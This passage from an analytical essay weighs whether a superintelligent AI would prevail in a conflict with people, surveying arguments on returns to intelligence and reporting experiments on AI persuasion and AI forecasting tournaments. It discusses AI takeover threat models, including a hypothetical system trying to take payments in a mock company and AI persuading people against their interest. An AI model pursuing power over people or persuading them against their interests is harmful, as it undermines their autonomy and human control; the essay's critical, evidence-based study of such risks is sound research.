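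Writers on AI have disagreed about such returns for years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, deals with the special case in which a machine uses its thinking to build a better machine. To show why the exact rate matters, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent, but he thinks we can ask whether self-improvement would also sustain itself.

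Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing. Suppose a million units of work produce log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, units of improvement. If those 20 units raise the machine's work to 1,000,020 units, the next round produces only about 0.00003 units more than the last. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. Part of the argument for an explosion is that our ancestors' cognitive abilities grew a great deal without exponentially more natural selection. He wants each side to write down its curve of returns and say which assumptions the historical record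 would falsify.

Even an intelligence explosion wouldn't prove that machines would win a conflict with people. A machine might become extremely good at designing machines, but that skill might help it only slightly against people who controlled the electricity supply.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepts that ability has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Some writers argue that the world's unpredictability sets a limit. Weather forecasts, for example, deteriorate because small measurement errors grow, and more thinking can't make up for missing measurements. Sotala points to the "superforecasters", the best performers in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a contest to forecast world events. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would score,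 they scored 0.25 after a year, against 0.37 for the project's other forecasters. They also did better than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data.

Sotala expects skill to grow where a field has stable patterns and gives clear feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters become experts, while stockbrokers mostly don't. He reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, where luck matters a lot but better moves reliably improve the odds. This favours the victory premise, though it doesn't show how much the odds improve.

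In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he thinks other factors often limit the "marginal returns to intelligence", just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Experiments take time, data may be missing, and people and laws slow things down. He expects intelligent systems to eventually find ways around many of these obstacles, and still predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

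Grace is more doubtful about conflicts. Besides her example of the Manhattan Project, she points out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power. She knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh differences in all of these.

These writers don't all list the observations they expect, but we can work most of them out:

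| Position | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's fizzle | Faster chips add so little useful work that companies stop buying them | Each generation of AI does much more useful work than the last |
| Yudkowsky's combustion | Growth speeds up gradually, with no system far ahead | One system leaves all the others behind within weeks |
| Yudkowsky's explosion | A system improves sharply without new chip factories | AIs do most AI research, but progress hardly speeds up |
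| Sotala | AI overtakes experts in fields with stable patterns and good feedback | AI reaches expert level in these fields and then stops improving |
| Amodei | Gains come quickly where little else is in short supply, and slowly elsewhere | Very able systems advance no faster even where nothing else holds them back |
| Grace | Richer and better-connected groups often beat cleverer rivals | The cleverer side usually wins, even when it starts with far less |

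It already looks doubtful that AI progress will fizzle out. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a handful of companies are spending huge sums to scale up language models, and this has driven much of the improvement in AI forecasting.

### Two predictions from 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI can far outperform humans at only a few real-world cognitive tasks, as it has in chess. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", the error that remains however well someone thinks. For example, even the best forecaster has only a one in six chance of predicting the roll of a fair die. They think humans already perform close to the limit on many of these tasks.

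They predict that AI won't "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Both predictions could prove false, which makes them more useful than the slogan about superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully." They acknowledge that it isn't clear how much slack to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

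*AI is not normal technology*, a critical response, treats both predictions as falsified or about to be. The record is less clear than that.

### The record on persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something neutral. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

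In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured how much further each persuader moved opinions than the control chat did. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, and they beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Shift beyond the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
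|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, so its figures add up to a slightly different total. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching lasted another eight hours and included a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

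In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or the control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

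These experiments meet the condition about trained humans very well, but they don't meet some of the others. The persuaders worked alone, not in teams, and had no automated tools during the conversations. More importantly, people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies here, so their prediction about self-interest has not yet been tested directly.

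The results do count against their reason for making it. If human persuaders were close to a limit, an AI shouldn't have beaten coached champions by four points or doubled the effect of ordinary canvassers. The limit may be lower when people have something to lose, but that is a different argument and would need its own evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the source of the advantage. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

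This comes close to measuring the returns to intelligence with resources fixed, and at that level there were none. With the same number of words and the same time as the debaters, the models changed no more minds, whatever other advantages they had. But it is unclear whether a machine's writing speed is a resource or part of its ability, and the same is true of its chips. If speed is part of the ability, the returns were large. Narayanan and Kapoor say that speed doesn't matter in most areas, and these experiments suggest that it matters in text-based persuasion. They could also treat slow writing as one of the minor weaknesses for which they wanted to allow some slack. Without a number for that slack, either reading fits their prediction.

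The gain also depends on when we measure the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied about policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Persuasive skill could therefore greatly help an AI that needs one signature today, but an AI that needs people to stay loyal for a year would have to keep talking to them.

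Researchers could test the prediction directly by giving each participant £50 to keep and rewarding persuaders for getting participants to hand the money to a stranger they had no reason to help. If AI persuaders got participants to give away much more than trained teams with simple tools did, the prediction would be false.

### The record on forecasting

The forecasting prediction has faced a better test. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run tournaments since 2024 that compare AI systems, called bots, with professional forecasters. Bots and professionals answer the same questions without the bots seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. A negative score means that the bots did worse. A score of −20 means, roughly, that they gave about 18% less probability than the professionals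 to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

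Other comparisons support the same conclusion. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Hindustan Times reported that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and that others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he thinks they are close.

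Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical method for making this comparison gets less reliable over time, and says the results fit AI matching human forecasters better than AI beating them. Some earlier claims of parity are weaker still, because researchers tested the systems on events that had already happened, which according to *AI forecasting in 2026* lets information about the answers leak into the test.

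Market prices are harder to beat, because they combine the judgements of many people and, increasingly, machines. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. Combining its forecasts with the market's did beat the market alone. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) covers 527 human and machine forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

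So the forecasting prediction has held up. In the Metaculus tournaments, AI hasn't outperformed a team of trained people, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor require. The tournaments don't match their conditions perfectly, because only some of the questions concern geopolitics and others cover business, sport, science and law. AI may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still put it behind superforecasters on these.

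The prediction has held so far with bots and humans about level, but this is weak support for it. A bot team that has climbed from −20 to almost 0 in about a year could be approaching a ceiling or passing through the human level on its way up. The score should stay near 0 in future seasons if human teams are close to the irreducible error, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, and become clearly positive if they aren't. We could define "meaningfully" so that the prediction fails if the bots average 5 points or more above the professionals in two successive seasons on about 100 geopolitical questions each. In spring 2026, with 99 questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points, so a 5-point lead would be detectable.

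### Better models, similar forecasts

Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own in the spring tournament, giving nearly all of them the same prompt. This comes close to holding resources fixed while varying the model. When Metaculus ranked these bots against one another, OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 8.46. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, a later and generally stronger model, scored 8.62. Both had 95% intervals of about 5 to 12, so the stronger model showed no detectable gain in forecasting real events.

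This doesn't show that better models never help. GPT-5.1 scored 11.32. Metaculus didn't design the comparison to measure returns to intelligence, and a better model may have little opportunity to use its extra ability when it gets a fixed news summary and one chance to answer. None of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten in the wider tournament, where competitors could build their bots however they liked. The winning bot ran several research services in parallel and combined forecasts from many runs, though Metaculus doesn't claim this is why it won.

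We need evidence like this flat result to test the restated claim. If we claimed that more capable models forecast better with the same prompt and news, we would have to predict how much better. The gain between these two models was about a sixth of a point.

### "It wasn't intelligent enough"

Suppose the system in the mock company succeeds in only 6 of its 20 attempts. A defender of the claim can say that it wasn't intelligent enough, and that a real superintelligence would have taken the payments. If defenders can always reply this way, no result can count against the claim, and the five steps serve no purpose.

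To keep the claim open to disproof, the defender has to fix the qualifying score before the contest and count every system that reaches it, whether it wins or loses. If a qualifying system loses, the defender may set a higher score but has to admit that the old claim was false. The new claim needs its own contest and a lower estimate for the arrival premise, since people are less likely to build a system that reaches the higher score.

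Sometimes the defender will have a good excuse. The developers may have trained the system on the test questions, so that its score overstated its ability. If we check and find that they did, we should discard the score, but we must also discard the scores of winning systems with the same problem. Likewise, an attempt should not count if the organisers' server crashed halfway through, provided everyone agreed beforehand that a crash would void an attempt.

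A defender might claim only that some level of intelligence would be enough, as Häggström does when he writes of a "sufficiently high" level. An AI's defeat couldn't refute this, because the defender could always propose a higher level. The claim isn't a tautology, since there might be no such level, but it is useful for judging AI risk only if it specifies a level that people might actually build. Enough soldiers could presumably storm any castle, but a commander needs to know whether his army is large enough.

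Sceptics could avoid being proved wrong in a similar way. If the £50 experiment went ahead and an AI persuaded most participants to give their money to a stranger, a sceptic could say that they must have wanted to help the stranger, so they hadn't acted against their own interest. If we infer people's interests from whatever they end up doing, nobody can be persuaded against their interest, and the sceptic's prediction becomes true by definition. To prevent this, the researchers could ask participants beforehand how much they would like to give the stranger, and count only what the persuader obtained beyond that.
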